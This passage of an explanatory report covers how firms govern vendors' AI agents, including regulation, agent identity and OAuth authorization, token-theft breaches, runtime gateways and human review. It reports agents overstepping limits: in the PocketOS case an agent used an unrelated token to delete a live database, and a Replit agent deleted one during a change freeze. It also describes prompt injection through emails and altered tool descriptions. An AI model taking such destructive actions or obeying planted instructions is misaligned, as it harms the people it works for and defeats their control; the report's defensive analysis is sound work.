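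Banks depend on a few cloud companies and model developers. A bank that wants test results, performance data or a list of subcontractors can't credibly threaten to leave, because there may be no comparable supplier. Some of the information may not even exist. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors argue that modern AI is so opaque that even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to supply the development records that examiners expect. They ask regulators not to criticize banks for failing to obtain information that isn't commercially available. A bank that can't get the information could use other sources, add its own controls, or accept some remaining risk with senior management's knowledge.

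The 2023 guidance already allows for much of this. If a bank can't get the information it wants, the guidance tells it to document the gap, understand the resulting risk and consider alternatives. The groups mainly complain that examiners apply the guidance inconsistently and sometimes treat it as a checklist. They add that examiners face almost no consequences for demanding too much paperwork but may damage their careers by missing a serious risk.

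If nobody has to obtain information about an agent, customers bear the consequences when it fails. A bank that could excuse every failure by citing its vendor's secrecy would have less reason to look for a more open vendor, and vendors would have less reason to disclose anything. A bank may be unable to obtain a model developer's test results, but it does decide whether an agent it knows little about can refund $200 or $20,000. Supervisors could excuse the missing test results and still fault the bank for giving the agent too much power. This would be consistent with the rule that outsourcing doesn't transfer responsibility.

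The groups also wanted the regulators to keep the guidance detailed, because the detail helps banks negotiate. A bank can show a reluctant vendor the passage that lists the information the bank should collect. Some participants worried that less detailed guidance would weaken this argument, and one cited the exclusion of agentic AI from the model risk guidance as a harmful example. Four months later, the agencies proposed guidance that gives banks more deference but omits the lists of factors to consider in contract negotiations and monitoring. Banks might therefore face less criticism for lacking information but find it harder to obtain.

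Banks could strengthen their position by pooling their requests to vendors. The report proposes a "common app", a standard set of questions for vendors that regulators would recognize. The FDIC is working with trade groups to create an independent body that would help certify whether bank suppliers meet the guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Such a body could ask a large vendor once for what thousands of banks now request separately. Like other certifiers, it would struggle to keep up with an agent that changes every month, and a shared questionnaire cannot establish whether an agent follows a particular bank's refund policy.

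### Supervising the suppliers directly

Regulators could also get the information themselves. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) explains that US bank regulators have traditionally held banks responsible for overseeing their vendors. But the Bank Service Company Act also lets regulators examine companies that provide services to banks. The trade groups suggest that banks report vendors that refuse reasonable requests, so regulators can decide which to examine first. They think even a credible threat of examination would make vendors more cooperative.

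The groups do not recommend relying on the act immediately. Regulators have a limited number of examiners, it is unclear which technology companies the act covers, and methods designed for banks may not suit a large AI developer. But according to the report, more than 4,000 banking organizations now have to assess their suppliers with far less bargaining power than the agencies have. A few examinations of the main model developers could replace a lot of duplicated and mostly unsuccessful work.

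So far the agencies have concentrated on core providers, the companies that run the account systems of many smaller banks. The OCC (2025) cited a survey finding that the three largest core providers served more than 70% of US depository institutions in 2022. On the same day as the proposed guidance, the agencies issued a statement on supervising some of these providers' services to community banks. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reported the agencies' concern that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. The same reasoning would apply to model developers, but the statement doesn't cover them.

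The European Union has gone much further by making many supplier terms mandatory. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Every contract for digital services must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data, and include termination rights. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include measurable performance targets, rights of access and audit, and a transition period at exit. A European bank negotiating over its refund agent can therefore tell the vendor that the law requires these terms. When an audit would affect a supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.

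DORA also requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for digital services and make it available to supervisors, who use the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on. But because the register is organized by contract, an agent can go unrecorded. If a vendor adds one to software under an existing contract, the firm may see no reason to create a new entry.

The EU's financial supervisors can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They can demand information, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A supplier that won't cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

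DORA addresses the banks' main complaint more directly than any US measure so far, because a large supplier finds it harder to refuse a regulator than a customer. Some participants in the American roundtable considered it too prescriptive, especially about subcontractors, and its mandatory terms do create work for small firms with simple suppliers. Supervisors focus on resilience, so they might learn that a cloud company has good backup systems without learning anything about how a particular agent running on its servers behaves.

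In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under rules in force since January 1, 2025, a designated supplier must test whether its important services can withstand disruption, assess itself every year, and report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers. The Treasury had designated no suppliers when the rules took effect. Banks remain responsible for their own arrangements with designated suppliers.

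In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that, unlike the US model risk guidance, explicitly cover AI agents. A financial firm would identify where it uses AI, keep an up-to-date inventory, and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The proposed controls include testing, human oversight, change management and attention to third-party risk. An inventory organized by use would be more likely than a list of contracts to catch an agent inside existing software.

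| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure** | 2023 third-party guidance | DORA | Critical third parties regime | AI risk guidelines (2025 consultation) |
| **Legally binding** | No | Yes | Yes, for designated suppliers | No |
| **What the firm lists** | Third-party relationships | Contracts for digital services | Not part of this regime | Uses of AI |
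| **Direct oversight of suppliers** | Possible under a separate law | Yes, once designated | Yes, once designated | Not part of these guidelines |

### How many firms track their vendors' agents

No regulator appears to have published a count of firms that inventory or assess their vendors' agents. The closest evidence from a regulator is a 2024 survey of 118 UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Three-quarters of the firms already used AI, and third parties supplied about a third of the uses they reported, up from 17% in 2022. Forty-six percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% claimed complete understanding. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models.

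The survey predates most commercial agents and covered AI in general. The firms also rated their own understanding, and those that claimed to understand a vendor's model completely may have been overconfident. Still, the results suggest that many firms had trouble understanding their suppliers' AI even before it could take actions such as issuing refunds.

Newer figures on agents come from companies that sell advice. American Banker cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature model for governing them. The article doesn't give the sample or define "mature," and Deloitte sells governance advice. The figure also covers companies in general, not only regulated ones. A firm with mature rules for the agents it builds may have none for an agent that arrives in a software update.

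## Identifying an agent and limiting the authority it is given

A deployer may not know how a vendor's agent works, but it decides which of its own systems the agent can reach and what the agent can do there. To enforce those decisions, each system has to identify the agent when it makes a request. Authentication is proving who or what is making a request, and authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do.

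### Four questions about a request

When the vendor's agent asks the retailer's payment system to refund a customer, the payment system needs answers to four separate questions:

| Question | Answer in the refund example |
|---|---|
| Which agent is calling? | The customer-service agent, and not some other program the vendor runs |
| Who operates it? | The vendor |
| For whom does it act? | The retailer |
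| What may it do? | Refund up to $200 on an existing order |

Even when a customer asks for the refund, the agent acts for the retailer because it spends the retailer's money. Nothing a customer types in the chat should add to the agent's authority.

Suppose the retailer instead gives the vendor the password to an account called "support", which 12 employees also use. The payment system can then verify only that the caller knows the password. The caller could be the agent, any of the employees, or a thief. If the agent starts overpaying, the retailer has to change the password to stop it, which cuts off the employees too.

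Lending the agent an employee's login is worse, because the records then name the wrong person. If the agent logs in as Maria, a support manager, and refunds $2,000, the records show that Maria issued the refund, though she may not have been working at the time. The agent can also do everything Maria's account allows, which may include issuing $5,000 refunds and opening staff files. When Maria leaves and the retailer closes her account, the agent stops working.

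### How an agent gets and loses permission

OAuth, the standard that most online services use for this purpose, lets a program act on somebody's behalf without knowing their password. If the retailer puts an MCP server in front of its refund system, a typical OAuth delegation has five steps:

1. The vendor registers its agent with the retailer's authorization server, the service that issues credentials. The agent gets an ID of its own.
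2. The agent requests permission to issue refunds. An administrator at the retailer logs in, sees which agent is asking and for what, and consents.
3. The authorization server issues an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder act within stated limits. The token has a scope (such as "create refunds"), a recipient (the refund server) and an expiry time (perhaps ten minutes away).
4. The agent attaches the token to every request. The refund server checks who issued the token, whether it is meant for this server, whether it has expired and whether its scope covers refunds.
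5. When the retailer wants to stop the agent, it revokes the permission, and the authorization server issues no more tokens.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, specifies how an agent obtains limited access. The agent's first request carries no token, so the server refuses it and replies with the scope the agent will need. The agent should then request only that scope. If it later attempts something the token doesn't cover, the server can refuse again and list the missing permissions, and the agent can request further consent.

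The recipient matters because an agent usually deals with several companies. If the vendor's agent sent its refund token to a delivery company's server by mistake, the delivery company shouldn't be able to use it to take refunds. MCP servers must therefore reject any token that wasn't issued for them.

An access token's expiry time limits the damage if the token is stolen. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens because a thief's requests look legitimate to the server. Agents that work for hours or days often also hold a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that they exchange for new access tokens. A stolen refresh token can be much more useful to an attacker than an access token with eight minutes left.

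Revocation may not take effect immediately. Many servers check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. If the agent received a ten-minute token at 9:00 and the retailer revoked the agent's permission at 9:02, such a server would keep accepting the token until 9:10. The retailer could have its refund server check every token with the authorization server, which adds a little delay, or block the agent's ID in the payment system.

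A scope such as "create refunds" also contains no dollar amount. If a customer persuades the agent to issue a $2,000 refund, the agent will send a valid token with the right scope, and every check in the fourth step will pass. The payment system has to check the amount against the $200 limit, regardless of the agent's instructions. It also needs a limit per order and per day, or the agent could issue ten refunds of $200.

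The retailer should run this check itself. If it gave the vendor a general payment key and relied on the vendor's server to apply the limit, it would again depend on code it can't see. A gateway that reads only the tool's name isn't enough either, because it can block the refund tool but can't distinguish a $200 refund from a $2,000 one.

For larger refunds, the retailer could create a separate scope that only a manager can grant, for one order at a time. It would have to keep these requests for approval rare, since a manager who sees 80 of them a day may start approving them without reading them.

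### Acting as a user or on behalf of one

An agent that uses Maria's login, or a token that names only Maria, is impersonating her. In a delegation, the token names both Maria and the agent. Both might allow the same refund, but only delegation lets the payment system treat the agent differently from Maria or lets an auditor tell their actions apart.

Impersonation is common because it requires no changes to existing systems. An agent that operates a web browser, for example, can click through a site without being identified as an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025) describes this, like most current practice, as opaque to outside services and a gap in accountability. According to *AI Identity*, companies that use unmodified OAuth 2.0 for agents end up either replaying the user's token or issuing broad, permanent keys.

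The usual remedy is a token exchange. The agent presents its own credential together with Maria's token, and the authorization server issues a new token that identifies Maria in one field and the agent in another. The payment system can then apply the lower of their two limits. If Maria may refund up to $5,000 and the agent up to $200, the agent may refund up to $200 on Maria's behalf. If the agent works for a trainee who may refund only $50, its limit is $50. The exchange doesn't apply this rule automatically. If the payment system ignored the agent's field, the agent could refund up to $5,000 on Maria's behalf.

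*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a stricter version with separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation. The user digitally signs the delegation token, which lists the agent's privileges and when they expire. An outside service could then confirm that the user knowingly granted those privileges, without relying on the vendor's account.

Often no employee is involved. When the retailer's agent answers a customer overnight, it acts for the retailer itself and uses its own token. No user's limit applies, so the agent's own limit has to be set correctly. The retailer should also record which employee is responsible for the agent, since the token won't identify one.

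### When one agent calls another

Authority should shrink each time an agent passes work on. The retailer's agent may read any order and refund up to $200. If it asks an outside billing agent to check the sofa invoice, the billing agent needs permission to read only that order, for a few minutes, and doesn't need permission to issue refunds. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, would require every delegation to reduce the scope of authority and the receiving system to check the whole chain of delegations.

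Inside one company, a single authorization server can enforce this by issuing a narrower token for each step. Between companies it is much harder. The billing company does not recognize the retailer's scope for refunds because it has its own authorization server, accounts and permission names. Model Context Protocol also forbids a server from forwarding a token it has received, so the server must get a separate one from the next company in the chain. This keeps a token from reaching places where it could be misused, but the next company may then see only the server that called it, not the retailer or agent behind the request.

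Companies could solve that by passing along a list of everyone in the delegation chain, but they have no standard format for one. *AI Identity* calls this a gap that blocks business adoption. It also notes that OWASP, a security nonprofit, includes the abuse of delegation chains in its list of the top ten risks for agents.

The billing agent may also have more authority than the agent that calls it. Suppose the billing agent's company lets it issue credits of up to $5,000. If it checks only that a request came from a known partner, an agent limited to $200 could request and receive a $2,000 credit. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for a caller that doesn't have it.

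A2A leaves most of these decisions to the companies that use it. Version 1.0 requires a remote agent to authenticate every request, but the remote agent's own policies determine what the caller may do. A remote agent that needs further permission can pause a task and ask the caller to obtain it. The specification recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that needs it, because a credential passed along a chain of agents is exposed to each of them. If companies do pass credentials along a chain, the specification recommends making them usable only by the agent that requested them.

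Revocation gets harder too. The retailer can stop its own agent, but it can't cancel a token that another company issued to the billing agent, or retrieve an invoice the billing agent has already read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a method that treats each delegation as a link in a network. If the returns and accounting departments have both authorized the same agent and the returns department withdraws, the agent keeps only the access that still has a valid path. However, this requires keeping track of the whole network, which no single company can usually do.

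The retailer's simplest solution is to give the billing agent no authority over money. The agent can recommend a refund, and the retailer's payment system can decide whether to pay it.

### What the standards cover

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a deployer can't assume that a product with MCP support checks who is calling. Omitting the check is reasonable for a server that runs on the user's own computer or publishes weather data. For servers that do check, the July 2026 revision now requires agents to verify which authorization server answered them and prohibits them from reusing credentials from one authorization server at another, according to the MCP announcement.

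The revision also discourages dynamic registration, which lets any program register itself automatically. Under the preferred method, an agent's ID is a web address where its maker publishes a description of it. The retailer could then accept only agents whose address belongs to the vendor's domain. An optional extension, Enterprise Managed Authorization, lets a company use its central login system to control which servers its employees' AI tools may connect to, instead of leaving the decision to each employee.

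A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* describes remote agents as standard web applications, and the protocol relies on existing security methods. The calling agent checks the remote server's web certificate and separately obtains the credentials specified in the Agent Card.

A company may also sign its Agent Card, but A2A doesn't require it to. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to the protocol, the two software kits it covers already include functions for signing and checking cards, so developers have little work to do. The signature doesn't make the card's claims true, because a fraudulent company can sign its own card. A signature is useful only if the caller has some reason to trust the key.

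SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) identifies running programs inside and between data centers. It gives each program an ID that names the organization responsible for it and a certificate that typically expires within hours, so nobody has to store a permanent password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE as one way to identify agents. The retailer couldn't assign a SPIFFE ID to an agent on the vendor's servers, but it could configure its systems to accept one assigned by the vendor.

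Agents that browse ordinary websites need another method, because most sites have no MCP server or authorization server for them. Traditionally a program identifies itself to a website with a line of text that any other program can copy. With Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key, so the website can confirm which company sent it. The Internet Engineering Task Force set up a working group on the method in 2025, and OpenAI has used these signatures for ChatGPT's agent. The signature usually doesn't identify the customer who sent the agent.

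When an agent buys something, it may be unclear what the customer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the customer's agreement in signed records called mandates. A shopper might sign a mandate for a gray sofa costing up to $900 and let an agent look for one, or approve a particular shopping cart and its exact price. If the agent then ordered a $2,000 sofa, the shop and the card company could see that the order exceeded the mandate. Unlike a typical OAuth scope, a mandate includes the amount, but it can't show whether the agent chose a good sofa.

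The standards answer different questions, so a deployer may need several of them:

| | Which agent? | Which operator? | For whom? | With what authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP authorization** | The registered application | Sometimes, through its web address | The user who consented, if there is one | Yes, by scope |
| **Signed A2A card** | The remote agent | The holder of the signing key | No | No, it only lists skills |
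| **SPIFFE** | The running program | The organization that issued the ID | No | No |
| **Signed web request** | Sometimes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| **Purchase mandate** | Not its main purpose | Not its main purpose | The buyer | Yes, for a purchase |

### How many servers check who is calling

Many deployed MCP servers don't require authentication. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones by sending each a standard greeting. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) used fixed tokens or API keys.

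The 40.55% figure overstates the danger to businesses, because most of the open servers in the researchers' random sample appeared to be tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one server, which its owner had meant for internal use, exposed more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The count also leaves out servers on private networks, where many companies keep their most important tools.

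Servers that use OAuth don't always implement it correctly. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server. Problems with dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The researchers could test only servers that allowed such registration, so the results provide little evidence about servers where an administrator approves each agent in advance. They do support the decision to phase out dynamic registration.

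In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on April 28, 2026, four days after it began looking. About 90 offered tools with names such as "run_command", and nine appeared to process payments. Censys read the lists of tools but did not try to use them, so some of these services might have refused an actual request. A retailer can test its own servers in a few minutes by sending them a request without a token from outside its network.

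### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposing a project to show how companies can apply existing standards, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would run the project. The center builds working examples from commercial products and publishes guides to them.

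Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to tie its identity to the human who approved the action, and whether that identity should be permanent or last for a single task. One of the hardest is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. This is easy for a refund agent, whose job is narrow. But an office assistant agent might need the calendar on Monday and the payroll system on Tuesday, and a company that grants both in advance has given it more access than it needs on either day.

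The paper's scope omits part of the problem that deployers of third-party agents face. It concentrates on agents used inside a company, where the company has more control over them and can see more of what they do. It leaves external agents "from untrusted sources" for possible later work. A contracted vendor isn't quite an untrusted source, but the retailer can't see as much of what the vendor's agent does as the project assumes. The stranger's shopping agent that visits the retailer's website is clearly out of scope.

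NIST accepted comments until April 2 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the program entry for a conference session on November 10. The entry still described the NCCoE project as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, lists a draft project description among the next steps. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

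Meanwhile, NIST began a series of blog posts. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with principles for building one. The most concrete result so far is a set of final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which NIST (2026) published on September 15 and which apply to more than agents. They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, as *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) explains. Two recent breaches show why tokens need this protection.

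### The Vercel breach

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems through an AI tool that Vercel, as a company, had never bought.

The tool was the AI Office Suite from the startup Context AI, whose agents could make presentations and documents and take actions in a user's other applications. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) explains that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, its email and document service, appear to have let an individual employee grant these permissions.

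In March, Context AI discovered an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired a security firm, notified one customer and shut down the affected systems. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken some of its users' OAuth tokens. The intruder appears to have used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From that account, the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that an application loads when it runs. They often include passwords and keys for databases and other services. Vercel told customers to replace any variables they hadn't marked as sensitive, and warned that deleting a project wouldn't help,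 because a stolen key still works after the project is gone.

Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, which many other companies build into their own products. It closed the incident on October 16.

Context AI emphasizes the employee's broad grant and Vercel's settings, while Vercel emphasizes the compromise of Context AI's application, which it says may have affected hundreds of users at many organizations. Both failures were necessary for serious harm. The stolen token would have been a minor problem if it had given access to only one folder, and the broad grant might never have caused harm if Context AI had kept its tokens safe.

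### The Salesloft Drift breach

A breach in August 2025 spread much further, even though the victims had deliberately chosen the product, Salesloft's AI chat agent Drift. Businesses put it on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so that it could look up contacts and save conversations.

An attacker stole the OAuth tokens for these connections from Drift's cloud systems and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organizations. The attacker searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other systems, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20.

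The attacker also tried to enter Okta, which sells identity software. Okta reported that the stolen token didn't work because it had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta has an interest in promoting such controls, but the case is useful because most other protections people recommend after a breach remain hypothetical.

| Control | Vercel, 2026 | Salesloft Drift, 2025 |
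|---|---|---|
| **Administrators approve outside applications** | Could have blocked the employee's grant | Little help, since customers had approved Drift |
| **Narrow scopes** | Would have reduced what the token could open | Would have reduced how much data the attacker could copy |
| **Tokens that work only from approved addresses** | Might have blocked the stolen token | Blocked it at Okta |
| **Revoking all tokens as soon as a vendor finds an intruder** | Would have stopped any use after March | Would have ended the copying earlier |
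| **Keeping passwords and keys out of readable records** | Would have protected customers' other systems | Would have protected customers' other systems |

Requiring a manager to approve each refund wouldn't have prevented either breach, because the attackers used the agents' credentials directly instead of acting through the agents. The systems that received the tokens were also working as designed, since the tokens were genuine.

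One defense against token theft is to tie each token to a secret key that the agent must use with every request, so that a copied token is useless on its own. This works only if the vendor stores the key separately from the token, since a thief who takes both can still use them. Another defense is to store customers' tokens in a separate service, sometimes called a token vault, so that the agent never holds them. The vault then becomes an attractive target, but a company can protect one vault more carefully than dozens of agents.

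A deployer can also prepare for a vendor's breach without the vendor's help. The retailer could keep a list of every application with access to its systems, remove access for those nobody has used for 90 days, and practice revoking the refund agent's access. Practicing could reveal, before a breach, that it takes two days to find the right administrator.

### What identity cannot establish

Even a perfectly authenticated agent can misuse its authority. If the retailer's agent refunds $150 to each of 100 customers whose sofas arrived undamaged, it will lose the retailer $15,000 without exceeding its scope or the $200 limit. An agent that follows instructions planted in a customer's email also keeps its ID, token and permissions. The payment system can't detect either problem from the credentials, so the retailer still needs to monitor what the agent does and require approval for some actions.

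An organization also can't tell from a verified name which model is running. The vendor registers an application and can later replace the model or rewrite its hidden instructions without changing the application's ID. Thousands of conversations may share that ID, so the organization may not be able to tell from a token which conversation led to a refund. Giving each task a separate identity would make such actions easier to trace. Adding the model's version to the agent's credentials would help only if somebody other than the vendor checked it, for example through hardware attestation.

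## Controls and records while the agent is running

An access token lets the refund agent into the payment system, but the retailer still has to judge each action the agent requests. The retailer can put its own software, often called a gateway, between the agent and its systems. The gateway checks each request against the retailer's rules, holds risky ones for a person to review, and records what happened.

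### One refund, from request to reversal

Suppose the customer with the damaged sofa persuades the agent to request a $2,000 refund. On the retailer's side, the request could go through six steps:

1. The gateway checks that the tool is on a list of allowed tools. The agent may look up orders, read delivery records and create refunds. If it tried to change a customer's bank details, the gateway would refuse, because that tool isn't on the list.
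2. Ordinary code compares the request with the refund policy. It takes the order total and any earlier refunds from the retailer's own database, and ignores claims by the agent such as "a manager has agreed to this".
3. Because $2,000 is above the $200 limit, the gateway holds the request and asks a manager. An approval covers only this order, amount and card, and expires after an hour.
4. If the manager approves, the payment system pays exactly that amount. The request has a unique number, so the system won't pay twice if the agent sends it again.
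5. The gateway logs the request and the outcome, including any refusal.
6. If the refund turns out to be a mistake, the retailer reverses it, if it still can.

The last step is the least reliable, because once the money reaches the customer's card, the retailer may have to ask for it back. The retailer could instead hold any refund above $100 for 24 hours, so that it has time to cancel. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. An agent could correct a shopping cart without approval, but it should need approval to cancel a nonrefundable ticket.

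A second AI model can help the rule check with matters of judgment, such as whether a photo shows real damage. But if the second model reads the same chat as the agent, a misleading message may fool both. The amount limit should stay in ordinary code.

### When the action stays on the vendor's servers

All six steps depend on the request reaching the retailer's systems, but many agents also act inside the vendor's product. If the vendor stores the retailer's customer records and sends its email, the agent can delete a record or promise a refund without contacting the retailer's systems.

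| Step | The action reaches the deployer's systems | The action stays on the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed tools** | The deployer enforces its own list | The deployer relies on the vendor's settings |
| **Rule check** | The deployer's code can block the action | Works only if the vendor runs the check or asks the deployer for a decision |
| **Human approval** | The deployer can hold any request | Works only if the product has an approval step |
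| **Execution** | The deployer's system carries out the action | The vendor's system carries it out |
| **Log entry** | The deployer writes its own | The deployer gets what the vendor chooses to export |
| **Reversal** | The deployer can use its own undo or backups | Depends on the vendor, or on a later step that the deployer controls |

A vendor could restore some control by having its agent ask the retailer's server for permission before each important action. The retailer would still have to trust the vendor to obey the answer.

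Without such a feature, the retailer can still limit its potential losses. If the vendor's product pays refunds from a linked account, the retailer can keep only $3,000 in it. It can export its customer records every night and store the copy with another company. It can also compare the agent's refunds with its bank statement every morning, which will keep an error from continuing for a month but won't prevent a wrong payment.

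### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database on April 24, 2026, after an AI agent sent a deletion command that nothing stopped. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway stored the data.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token, and found one in an unrelated file. A single command then deleted the live data in nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars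 and emails while renters arrived to pick up cars.

Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command and reports that Railway recovered all the data. Crane wrote before the recovery. Abdelwahab and Crane agree that the token had far more authority than PocketOS needed, and that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's dashboard, which people use, would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

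Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the tokens and the backups. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, and that PocketOS had created this one only to manage web addresses. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

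Neither Cursor nor Anthropic, the companies behind the agent, had made a comparable statement by the time the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and it replied with a list of rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The rule the agent quoted also covered only destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, and didn't mention databases.

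A clearer rule might not have helped. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite instructions to wait for human approval (Fortune, 2025). Both cases support Crane's conclusion that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the systems the agent connects to have to enforce them.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. It also offers agents an MCP server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using this server therefore can't "go rogue" is too strong, because PocketOS's agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by using a stored token with an older interface. A list of allowed tools does little to restrict an agent that can also run any command.

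IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) recommends isolating backups, basing controls on an action's impact, and preparing an incident plan before deploying an agent. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company without help from Cursor or Railway.

### How much a human reviewer can check

Crane also wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. This works well for deleting a database, which should happen rarely, but refunds are much more common. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the gateway holds 2% of them, a manager who spends three minutes on each of the 200 held requests will need ten hours. Clearing them all in one hour leaves 18 seconds for each, barely enough to open the order.

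*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used coding agents for work. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and those who did mostly glanced at its log. One developer found that an agent seldom got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it and start over.

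The reviews also varied. One developer read and approved every line, while others assumed that the agent had followed its stated plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Reviewing was harder because the developers hadn't written the code, and they had to review it again after every fix.

Seventeen interviews can't establish how common these habits are, and twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Participants also tended to give agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. The results may be too optimistic for a refund desk, because these experienced users understood the agent's work and could often test it before anyone relied on it.

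Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight gets worse with practice. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention (approval fatigue). They also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills fresh. The paper bases its argument on a review of existing research and reports no new experiment. It cites the interview study, and Passi co-wrote both, so the two aren't independent evidence. But it also draws on decades of automation research, including a 1983 paper by Bainbridge that described the same loss of skill among operators of automated systems.

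Mitchell and her colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognize fatigue, rotating them, and preserving their expertise. The retailer could have each reviewer handle some complaints from start to finish. It could also show reviewers the order, the delivery record and the exact amount before the agent's recommendation, because people tend to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. This information should come from the retailer's database, since a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may miss whatever the agent missed.

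To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, the retailer could slip in 20 invented requests a week that clearly break the policy. If reviewers approve six of them, the approval step is stopping only 70% of obvious mistakes.

The retailer can also send reviewers fewer requests. If half of the 200 daily requests are for between $200 and $250, raising the limit to $250 would save reviewers five hours a day. If all 100 of those requests were undeserved, the retailer could lose up to $25,000 a day, so it should first check a sample to see how many it would have refused.

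### When a connected tool changes

A tool can change after a manager approves it. Suppose the retailer lets its agent use a delivery company's tracking tool. The agent learns how to use the tool from a written description, and the delivery company could add an instruction there to include the customer's phone number with every query. The company could also change the program behind the tool without changing the description.

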